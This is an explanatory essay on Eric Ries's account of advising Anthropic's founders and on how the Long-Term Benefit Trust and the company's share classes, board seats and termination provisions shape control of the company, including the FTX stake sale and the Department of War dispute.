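# Eric Ries's advisory role in Anthropic's governance and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

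## What did Eric Ries do for Anthropic, and how do we know?

Eric Ries is an American entrepreneur and author. By his own account, he helped the founders of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, write their safety commitments into the company's legal structure. He became known for *The Lean Startup* (2011), in which he advised founders to show customers a rough early version of a product and revise it based on their response. He later founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange meant to make it easier for public companies to plan for the long term, and co-founded Answer.AI, a research lab, with the machine-learning teacher Jeremy Howard. His book *Incorruptible*, which Authors Equity published in May 2026, is about why companies drift from their original purposes and includes Anthropic as an example.

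Ries advised Anthropic on corporate governance, the rules that settle who controls a company. A corporation's board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the leadership. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may put the interests of customers or the public ahead of those of stockholders, and Anthropic took no side on this when it announced its own arrangements in 2023. It argued that the incentives matter more than the legal answer, because these mechanisms all push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests.

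Ries regards shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a company exists to enrich its shareholders, as a recent mistake. According to The Business Engineer's interview summary, *Eric Ries on AI, Governance & The Architecture of Trust*, he traces it to a series of Delaware court cases in the 1980s. But the Michigan Supreme Court had already held in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* in 1919 that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. His practical point, that a company is bound by its charter rather than its mission statement, still holds. In *How to build a company that can't be corrupted*, he told the podcaster Aakash that Silicon Valley Bank had a mission statement about helping innovative companies, while its charter gave its purpose as any lawful act or activity.

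A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If its directors think a profitable model is dangerous, the charter gives them a legal basis for holding it back but doesn't require them to. Stockholders still choose the directors, and members of the public harmed by a bad decision have no vote and no right to sue.

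Anthropic addresses that gap with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees hold no Anthropic equity and elect part of the company's board. The trust's share had reached four of the seven seats by October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Ries's account of his advice

The fullest account is in *Eric Ries*, a Mixergy podcast interview with Andrew Warner. Ries met the Anthropic team just after they left OpenAI over a dispute about AI safety. The dangers they described sounded to him like distant science fiction, but they told him the work could not wait. He told Aakash that they were "still figuring out the seed round", the first sale of shares to outside investors.

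The founders worried about how much money they would have to raise. They first planned to take it only from people who shared their values, and they were in a position to be choosy. Ries asked them what would happen if they were wrong about those people. He meant that an investor might only seem to share their values, or might sincerely share them but later give in to temptation, since the founders were already talking about a technology worth trillions of dollars. Careful selection at the start can catch some investors of the first kind, but it can't do much about the second, because the temptation comes years after the investment. According to Ries, the founders took the question seriously and set out to build a structure that would hold even if somebody tried to betray the mission.

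Ries told Aakash that they then had to defend the idea for two years while they raised their Series A and Series B (the funding rounds that follow the seed), and that he thinks they adopted the trust in the Series C. Anthropic's chronology matches this and adds that the company wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to look for weaknesses in the legal design and search for suitable members. When the Series C closed, it amended its charter to create the Class T share, which gives the trust the right to elect and remove directors.

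The missing step matters for dating Ries's influence because investors had already accepted some form of the idea in writing by the Series A. If his question helped produce the basic design, it did so in the few months between the founders' departure from OpenAI and that round. Anthropic spent the next two years strengthening that written commitment.

### The FTX episode

Ries cites the collapse of FTX as evidence that his question was a good one. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was an early backer of Anthropic. Anthropic's founders thought FTX's leaders had a similar outlook to their own because those leaders professed a commitment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ries told Mixergy that "huge chunks" of Anthropic stock were then auctioned to any investor who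 wanted them, including people who were "super, super unaligned", and that the structure therefore turned out to be extremely important.

Some of this can be confirmed. FTX had paid $500 million for a stake of about 8% in Anthropic. In March 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy estate filed to sell most of that stake for $884 million, and Blockworks identified the main buyers from court documents. The largest, ATIC Third International Investment Company, agreed to pay nearly $500 million. It is an affiliate of Mubadala, which has ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, a trading firm, took nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity took over $44 million. Haqshanas reported in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the estate later sold its remaining 15 million shares for about $30 each, raising more than $450 million. Anthropic's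 founders had not picked these buyers for their views on AI safety.

However, Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers in the auction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic, told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. Executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report that survives as Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024).

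A bigger difficulty for Ries's telling is that FTX's shares were Class B stock, which carried no votes. Nobody who bought them could elect or remove a director. Nor, probably, could the buyers have helped to strip the trust of its powers: the charter text in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* leaves non-voting preferred stock out of the shareholder votes needed for such a change. (That assumes FTX's shares belonged to this category, as their lack of votes suggests.)

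The episode is good evidence that Ries was right to ask his question, but poor evidence for the value of the trust. The founders had chosen FTX as an investor for its values, but it failed and its stake passed to strangers, which is almost exactly the danger he had raised. But Anthropic's protection came from non-voting shares and a right to vet buyers, which a company can have without a trust. Ries could fairly answer that these are structural protections too, and that a large investor can influence a company without voting, because the company will want more money later. His term "financial gravity", the pressure that pulls successful companies away from their mission, covers that kind of influence. Even so, the trustees had no hostile vote to defeat. The sale would have been a real test of the trust if FTX had held ordinary voting stock.

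### How strong is the evidence for his role?

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ries, who describes his role as small. He told Mixergy that he played "a very bit part", and used almost the same words on Software Engineering Daily, adding that he wanted neither credit for Anthropic's success nor responsibility for the many other things it has done. He went slightly further with Aakash, saying that he had a role in making the structure and naturally thinks well of it. In a June 2026 Q&A with Hacker News readers, *I'm Eric Ries, author of "The Lean Startup" and new book "Incorruptible"*, he said in a parenthesis that he had helped several notable companies with their governance, "yes, including Anthropic". In his February 2026 newsletter *Can AI resist corruption?*, he praised the trust as a form of "constitutional governance" without mentioning his involvement.

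People who introduce Ries make stronger claims about his role. Mixergy's biographical note says he "helped shape governance structures" for AI companies like Anthropic. When Warner, the host, asked whether he had helped the founders codify their commitments, Ries said yes, then played down his part. The Business Engineer more carefully describes him as "one of the people" the founders consulted, which is probably more accurate.

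The most inflated description is in the blurb for another podcast, Masters of Scale's *Why success destroys the companies we love*, which promises an account of what Ries "witnessed firsthand" in Anthropic's clash with the US government. That dispute, over the government's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, came years after the seed round. When Ries described it to Warner, he cited details an outsider could have known: a court ruling, the lost $200 million contract, Claude's rise to number one, and a friend's video of thank-you messages chalked on the pavement outside Anthropic's offices.

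*Incorruptible* apparently describes a phone call to Ries from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the company's early years. Aakash told Ries it was one of the craziest passages in the book. Ries neither disputed this nor retold the story. He answered that he had met the team right after they left OpenAI, then moved on to what they were worried about. A call from Amodei would add that the founders sought Ries out, but it would not show how much of his advice they used. The excerpt in Fortune, Ries (2026), *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, also opens with a phone call, but the caller is an unnamed scientist, "The Professor", who is building an AI system to design medicines. The excerpt does not mention Anthropic.

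Anthropic's founders might have wanted to talk to Ries because he was known for worrying about how investors change companies. Blank (2026), a review by the entrepreneurship teacher Steve Blank, traces the core ideas of *Incorruptible* to Ries's work on the Long-Term Stock Exchange in 2019, so Ries already had this reputation when the founders were looking for money.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust does not name Ries. In it, the company thanked John Morley of Yale Law School; David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini; and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman, of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors, for helping to design the trust and "red team" it, that is, attack the design in search of flaws. Morley, Berger and Simmerman's own description, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, does not name Ries either. In it, they identify themselves as the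 outside counsel who designed and drafted the arrangement and add that they worked closely with Feldman and Berman.

Ries's omission from both acknowledgements is only weak evidence against the modest claim that he advised Anthropic. The acknowledgements cover the people who turned an idea into a working legal instrument, and could easily leave out a friendly adviser who asked a sharp question two years earlier. The omission is strong evidence against describing Ries as the trust's designer, a title he has not claimed. It also leaves his story without outside confirmation. A former Anthropic employee challenged Ries on Hacker News about whether the structure had made any difference and did not dispute that he had advised the company, but this is weak support because the employee may not have known.

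### The PBC form or the trust?

The record does not show which part of the structure Ries advised on. Anthropic became a PBC before it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Morley and colleagues. The earliest charter that Willison (2026) found, from 2021, already commits the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the present wording about humanity's long-term benefit. Ries met the founders around the time of the seed round, so they may have settled on the PBC form before they met him, or he may have encouraged it.

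Ries recommends the public benefit corporation (PBC) to almost everyone. He told Software Engineering Daily that founders should file as a PBC if they care about anything besides enriching shareholders, and Answer.AI converted to one. In his account of Anthropic, he says he helped the founders "encode these commitments into your company structure", but he does not say that he proposed a PBC.

Ries's question, "What if you're wrong about your investors?", points toward the trust. It is about control, and a PBC charter leaves the investors' control of the board intact, so some outside check on the board is a natural answer. But Ries doesn't say that he proposed a trust, a committee or a special class of shares, and he says the founders went off to find a solution. The evidence shows at most that he pressed them on the problem early and that the lawyers worked out the answer.

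### What he stands to gain

Ries has several reasons to want the Anthropic story told. He is selling a book, *Incorruptible*, and said in June 2026 that he had spent months doing hundreds of interviews and events about it. Anthropic is the book's most topical case. He also helped start Virgil, a law firm for startups, which prepared the sample term sheets and incorporation documents that readers can download through codes in the book. Founders persuaded by the book are therefore potential clients. The Long-Term Stock Exchange also depends on companies caring about the problems he describes. He has been open about these connections, and they don't make his account false, but they do give him a motive to stress Anthropic's governance structure when he explains why the company has done well.

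It is unclear whether Ries owns any of Anthropic. He disclosed no shares or fee when he discussed the company with Warner, Aakash and Software Engineering Daily, but he didn't rule them out. Startups often pay early advisers in stock, and even a tiny grant from around the time of the seed round would now be worth a great deal. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which begins the process of selling shares to the public.

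## How does the trust work, and what does Ries say it is for?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The people who bought them cannot vote on most of the company's directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven.

### The Class T share and the board

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove those four directors. Anthropic says in its October registration statement that the share carries no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters. The share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

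The trust gained the power to elect directors in stages. Under the original plan, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, moving up when enough time had passed or Anthropic had raised enough money. In 2023 Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic chose stages because it thought a young company often works best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. The board has since grown to seven, so a majority now takes four seats.

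The table shows the board as loops listed it on October 7, 2026, with the voting rules that took effect at the listing.

| Director | Who elected them | Who fills the seat after the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
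| Vacant since May 2026 | The trust (Jay Kreps, who resigned) | The trust |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | Stockholders generally; the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Common stockholders | Stockholders generally; the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock | Stockholders generally; the founders have 50.1% of the vote |

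Anthropic's documents confirm much of this. The registration statement names both Amodeis as directors and states that the trust's directors make up a majority of the authorized seats. Anthropic also announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan. The announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had chosen him, so loops inferred his place in the table by elimination. A Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, puts Liddell and Narasimhan on the board's safety and risk committee and describes Hastings as the lead independent director. It does not mention a successor to Kreps.

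With the seat empty, the board has three of the trust's directors and three others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. So the trust could lose a vote to him even when it is entitled to a majority. The trustees can fill the seat, but by October they had left it empty for about five months.

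### The trustees and what they are told

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first group after a year-long search. The serving trustees now choose new ones, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly reassess one another.

Four of the places were filled at the time of the October filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He is the only original trustee still serving.
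- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic announced his appointment on July 9, 2026, although Lichtenberg says he joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist to the trust that controls its board*, reported.

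The fifth place has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Besides holding no equity, trustees take no share of Anthropic's profits, and the company pays them only for their time and service. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It doesn't stop a trustee from moving straight into a senior job at the company, as Cuéllar did, and a trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason not to make trouble. (There is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's conduct.)

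Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, set up to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues say the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They do not mention any such right for the public, whose long-term benefit is the trust's purpose.

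The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work whose cost clearly outweighs its value to the trust. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain major steps, but it doesn't need their consent. According to loops, these steps include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

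### What could the trustees do about a dangerous model?

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on Friday, and on Monday the trustees conclude that it is too dangerous.

The trustees can ask for the safety test results, and the known grounds for refusal don't clearly cover them. They can object to the board and the executives, whom they advise as part of their role, and urge the directors they elected to act. But they cannot order a halt. Anthropic says in its registration statement that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They also might not get advance notice, because the two known examples of such notice concern a model or the company changing hands, not an ordinary product release.

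The directors are in a stronger position, since a majority of them could tell the executives to wait. It is less clear whether the executives have to bring the question to them. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, said he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such decisions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

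If the directors decline to act, the trustees can change the board. Their best first move would be to fill the vacant seat, because a fourth director could turn a 3–3 tie into a majority without the trustees having to dismiss anyone. If the other directors they had elected also disagreed with them, the trustees could remove those directors and elect new ones. Four like-minded directors could delay the release or, in the extreme case, replace the chief executive.

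The trustees would still not control the outcome. They can pick directors who share their concerns, but the charter permits directors to hold back a dangerous model without requiring them to, so the directors must use their own judgment.

The trustees also have only four days until Friday, which is little time to find suitable directors for one of the world's most valuable companies. Unless they keep a list of willing candidates, the model will probably be released before the new directors arrive. The directors could then withdraw it, since customers use Anthropic's models over the internet and do not hold copies, but they could not undo any harm it had already caused.

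The power to replace directors therefore suits a lasting disagreement much better than an emergency. It may also work without being used, because directors who know that the trustees can remove them have a reason to take the trustees' advice seriously. This is mostly how Anthropic expected the trust to work. In 2023 it said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the board to make the important decisions, with a majority of directors answerable to the trust.

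### Ries's case for a mission guardian

Ries argues that a very valuable technology attracts people who want to seize or misuse it, so somebody has to protect the company's founding purpose. He calls the person or body with the power to do this the mission guardian.

Ries also uses an engineering term, "structural integrity", for a company's ability to keep its promises under pressure from investors, buyers or governments. Both this term and "financial gravity" reflect the idea that good intentions are not enough. In his February 2026 newsletter, Ries wrote that corruption in modern organizations is the predictable result of building organizations that were never designed to withstand success, scale or financial pressure, and not mainly the work of bad people.

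Anthropic's finances illustrate what Ries means by gravity. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large has to keep its revenue growing, however sincere its directors are. The trust does improve structural integrity by changing who can dismiss most of the directors, but it doesn't reduce what the company has to pay.

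Technology companies often deal with investor pressure by giving a founder enough votes to outvote everybody else. Ries prefers having a second body to giving a founder permanent control, and he compares the arrangement to the branches of government. A founder with permanent control can resist investors, but nobody can overrule the founder if they change their mind, become greedy or are wrong.

Anthropic now has both the trust and founder control. Its seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public stockholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the founders'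 control is not permanent, but it could last for decades. This structure is much closer to the model Ries distrusts than the trust alone would be, although no single founder holds control and the founders do not control the trust's four board seats.

The comparison with government works well for a parliamentary system. The trustees can dismiss directors without running Anthropic, much as a parliament can dismiss ministers without running their departments. The comparison works less well for a US president, who can veto a particular bill.

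Anthropic justified the trust differently in 2023. It said that AI could create large externalities, meaning serious harm to people who never deal with the company, and that ordinary corporate governance gives those people no influence. Ries worries mainly about someone turning a good company bad. Anthropic's argument applies even if nobody does, because well-meaning founders competing to release the best model could also take too much risk with other people's safety. On that view, the trust must be able to restrain the founders as well as protect them from investors, which is harder.

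### Ries's claims about the trust

Ries has said that the trust has "effectively veto power", and some journalists have described it similarly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. But that report appeared four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can override the company on safety and stop a model release. He also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that neither the trust nor its trustees have any authority over day-to-day decisions.

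Chaudhry's description fits Anthropic's filing better. A veto stops a decision at once, without anyone else's agreement. The trustees would have to work through directors who might disagree with them, and with one seat empty they might not have the votes. Ries's word "effectively" is partly justified, because trustees who control a majority of the board can eventually get most of what they want. An unpublished agreement might give them a stronger right, but it would be odd for Anthropic to hide a safety veto that it would benefit from advertising.

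Ries has also described the trustees as AI safety experts. This was partly true at the start, when they included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. None of the four trustees named in October built their career in that field. Their backgrounds are in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Stubbs comes closest, having advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). That work gave him useful experience of adopting AI, which is different from knowing how to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

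Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may be a reasonable choice. The trustees' main task is to select directors and notice when the company is drifting, and Bernanke has more experience running a powerful institution in a crisis than most safety researchers do. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for expert help on technical questions, but they would then depend on the company they are supposed to check, unless they found their own advisers.

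Ries makes his strongest claim in the February newsletter, where he wrote that the trust protects Anthropic's mission "in perpetuity", regardless of changes in leadership or other factors. The Class T share has no expiry date, and the trust can outlast every founder. But "in perpetuity" is too strong, because a large enough majority of stockholders can reportedly change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to disappear one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by KSL.

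Ries calls the trust the kind of structure that everyone will need to rely on. Anthropic was more cautious in 2023, when it called the trust an experiment and said that the company was not yet ready to present it as an example for others.

### Zeiss, Novo Nordisk and the survival figure

Ries argues that structures of this sort have a long record of success. His main examples are foundation-owned companies, which are for-profit businesses controlled by a separate foundation, such as the German optics company Zeiss. Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846, and his partner, the physicist Ernst Abbe, established the foundation in 1889. Ries has given two different dates when telling the company's story, but the discrepancy doesn't affect his argument. After the Second World War the company split in two, and the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the works in Jena. The foundation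 survived in West Germany and the business reunited after 1990, so Zeiss is good evidence that foundation ownership can last. The expropriation also shows that no ownership structure can stop a government that is willing to seize a company's property.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, is a closer parallel because its shares trade publicly while a foundation controls most of the votes. The foundation has successfully used the same kind of power that Anthropic's trustees have. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how quickly to change the board. But the company was losing ground to competitors, and the foundation was trying to make it more successful. Anthropic's trustees might one day have to use their power in a way that makes Anthropic less successful.

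Ries also says that about 60% of foundation-owned companies reach year 50, against 10% of other companies. The figure appears to come from research on Danish companies by Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School, although advocates of foundation ownership usually quote it for 40 years, not 50. The researchers compared companies that foundations already owned with companies that had other owners. Ownership was not assigned at random, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of foundation ownership from the effect of earlier differences between the companies.

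Selection bias could be very large here, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. The Zeiss company was 43 years old when Abbe established his foundation. If 10% of ordinary companies reach year 50 and the risk is the same every year, about 4.5% of them disappear annually. At that rate, a company that has reached year 39 has about a 60% chance of reaching year 50. If foundations typically acquired companies at around that age, and survival was counted from each company's founding, selection could produce the whole sixfold gap even if foundation ownership had no effect. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry would remove much of this bias, but founders who give their companies away may also have run them more cautiously from the start.

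Some of the survival effect is probably real, because companies often disappear when someone buys them, and a foundation that refuses to sell prevents that. This favors the structure for Ries's purposes, since he wants a mission guardian to stop takeovers, among other things. But a company that survives for a century counts as a success in survival figures even if it abandoned its mission in the first decade.

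Anthropic's trust also differs from foundations like Novo Nordisk's because it has no financial stake in the company. Those foundations own large stakes in their companies and use the income to make grants, so they benefit when the business does well. Having no stake makes Anthropic's trustees freer to put safety ahead of profit, but it also means that the record of foundation-owned companies is mostly evidence about owners that profit from the business.

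## How far can the trust protect Anthropic's mission?

Ries doesn't think a legal structure can make a company good. In his Hacker News Q&A, he compared a structure to a shell, which protects whatever is inside but cannot make it healthy.

Ries gave Aakash the example of Johnson & Johnson. Robert Wood Johnson II, who took control in 1932, wrote a credo that put patients, doctors and nurses first and shareholders last. He had it carved into limestone blocks eight feet high at headquarters, and he fired his son for violating it. After Johnson died, the company went through a series of scandals. Ries thinks the worst was the asbestos in its baby powder. He says people who walked past the credo every day covered it up.

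Johnson & Johnson's story supports the case for a protective governance structure, because the company had good values but nobody with the power to enforce them once Johnson was gone. Google is a better example of such a structure's limits. Its founders kept control through shares with extra votes, and nobody took the company over, but Ries told Mixergy that long-serving employees who left still wrote about "creeping mediocrity" and the loss of something precious.

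Ries also warns founders against relying on any single protection. On Software Engineering Daily, he compared doing so to being a video game character who wears magical shoulder armor and nothing else, so an enemy can stab them somewhere else. In the same interview, he listed companies that had kept their integrity after going public, but said it "remains to be seen" whether Anthropic will. He gave the interview in early June 2026, more than five months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

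### The dispute with the Department of War

Ries told Aakash that Anthropic seems more courageous than other AI companies partly because of Dario Amodei's character and partly because of the structure around him. He said most first-time founders back down when the stakes get high because nothing protects them if they don't.

His main example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and gave up a $200 million contract. At the end of February 2026, the department announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that would push defense contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California temporarily blocked the designation.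 According to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the court ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case.

Ries told Masters of Scale that Anthropic was clearly right to resist, although the company had not consulted him and he was not an insider to the decision. (He also said that he is "not an investor or anything" in Anthropic. That rules out his having bought shares, but perhaps not his having received some for his advice.)

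Warner suggested on Mixergy that the trust was why Anthropic had refused, and Ries agreed. But the trust mainly protects executives from investors, and this pressure came from a government. The trust could explain the refusal only if investors would otherwise have made Amodei give in, and Ries names no investor who tried. The refusal also came before the trust's directors became a majority of the board in April, when Narasimhan joined.

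Investors had little reason to revolt in any case. Claude went to number one in the App Store, and the lost contract was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, which Mowshowitz reports reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Ries fairly points out that nobody could have known this in advance. The designation could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract, and he assumes that many of its usual advisers told it not to make a fuss. Amodei may have found it easier to refuse because he knew that investors could not easily dismiss him. If so, the structure had a real effect, but the record would not show it.

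### The exchange with a former employee

The best challenge to Ries's claim came in the Hacker News Q&A, from the former Anthropic employee, who posts as lebovic.

lebovic did not attribute much to the structure and was wary of Ries using Anthropic as a positive example. The credit belonged to particular people, mostly in the early research and infrastructure teams, who had close personal relationships and would not go along with things that violated their values. Parts of the company regularly went "corrupt" as it grew. Sometimes the remedy was that employees without management roles raised the problem, Amodei talked to them, and he then shook things up. But this took time and never fully reversed the damage. lebovic trusted specific people at Anthropic, but not the organization.

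Ries called the comment "very astute" and answered with the image of the shell. But he added that you are "kidding yourself" if you think Amodei's courage would be possible under a conventional structure.

lebovic then asked him for an example. Had anything happened that would not have happened at an ordinary company, or at a PBC without the trust? lebovic could not think of anything. The structure had attracted many people to Anthropic, lebovic said, but it was not clear that it had had any practical effect.

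Another reader suggested the dispute with the Department of War, since nothing similar had happened at OpenAI or Google. lebovic replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI had swapped governance structures, each would probably have made the same decisions. If Anthropic's refusal had destroyed its revenue, a conventional board that the founders did not control might have removed the company's leaders. But OpenAI and Google faced no such loss either, and their leaders chose differently.

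Ries answered by asking who chose the structure in the first place, and called it a chicken-and-egg situation. lebovic accepted this but pointed out that the reader had asked whether a different structure would have changed the decision.

I think lebovic made the stronger argument in this exchange. Ries never gave an example, and his last question weakens his argument. If the founders' convictions produced both the trust and the refusal, we would see both even if the trust had no effect.

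Ries and lebovic were partly talking about different dangers. lebovic described a company decaying from the inside as it hires the wrong people, and a trust that elects directors can do little about that. Ries was more worried about attack, and later in the thread he told another reader that a structure can also be "actively destroyed from the outside". A trust that prevents such attacks would look useless as long as nobody attacked.

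Ries's case would be much stronger with evidence that investors had tried to replace Amodei and given up because of the trust, or with board minutes showing the trust's directors forcing through a costly safety decision. The best test of lebovic's view would come after the founders leave. If Anthropic then abandoned its principles with the trust still in place, it would show that the people had mattered more than the trust.

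### What has the trust done besides appoint directors?

lebovic gave one example of how the structure had attracted people: a safety policy that only the trust could override. This was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous models. The first version, from September 2023, implicitly required Anthropic to pause training if its models got ahead of its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that people compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them.

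In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The published policy let the board approve changes after consulting the trustees, so the trust's formal role was weaker than lebovic remembered. Either the trustees accepted the change or they failed to prevent it. They may have had good reasons to accept it, since a company that pauses alone could let less careful rivals take the lead. But many people had joined Anthropic believing that this promise would bind the company, and the trust did not preserve it.

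In the same month, the same leaders under the same structure kept their limits on military use and gave up their promise to pause. This is awkward for Ries because the structure can't explain why they kept only one of the two commitments, though it may have made both decisions easier by keeping investors at a distance.

The trustees can also request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to *The Filing* on thesythesis.ai. This power could be useful because it would give them expert advice from outside the company. The best evidence that the power matters would be a review that led Anthropic to delay or change a model.

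On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first main stage of building its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ries hopes a protected company will make this sort of decision. But Amodei and his co-founders now control most of the stockholder vote on general matters, so he had protection from investors with or without the trust.

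### Can stockholders end the trust?

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The third way, the termination power, needs only a supermajority of stockholders, and the trustees cannot veto it.

Anthropic's lawyers call this power a failsafe against the trustees' actions. A good reason to have one is that the trustees choose their own successors, so without a failsafe a foolish or corrupt group could keep control of most of the board indefinitely. Ries objects to founders with permanent control for much the same reason. But stockholders are most likely to want to use the power when the trustees have done something expensive, which may be when the trust is working as intended. The lawyers partly addressed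 this by making the required supermajority grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

In 2024 AI Lab Watch argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be or published the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers and duties. A few big investors such as Amazon and Google might have been able to reach the threshold together. Even if they never did, the threat could have made the trustees timid.

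AI Lab Watch later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and became less worried. It read the certificate to mean that the Class T share lasts until the trust decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers while the share exists. This reading seemed "crazy" even to AI Lab Watch, presumably because it gives the trust so much protection.

Changing the trust's powers has required 85% of the voting power since November 2025, according to an automated check of the certificate by Longterm Wiki (2026). An alternative route has a 75% threshold that depends on stock held by the founders. According to AI Lab Watch, amending the relevant parts of the charter also requires the votes of at least 75% of the board.

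The board requirement may be the stronger protection. On a full board of seven, 75% means six directors, so the three directors the trust does not elect would need at least three of the four it does elect to join them. The trustees could remove any director who was about to join them.

This is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent. The stockholders' power may operate through the trust agreement. They might leave the Class T share unchanged but change who the trustees are, or how the trustees may use it. The trust would then formally keep all its powers while somebody else decided how to use them. This is why it matters that Anthropic kept the agreement private.

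The termination power was still a concern shortly before the listing. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

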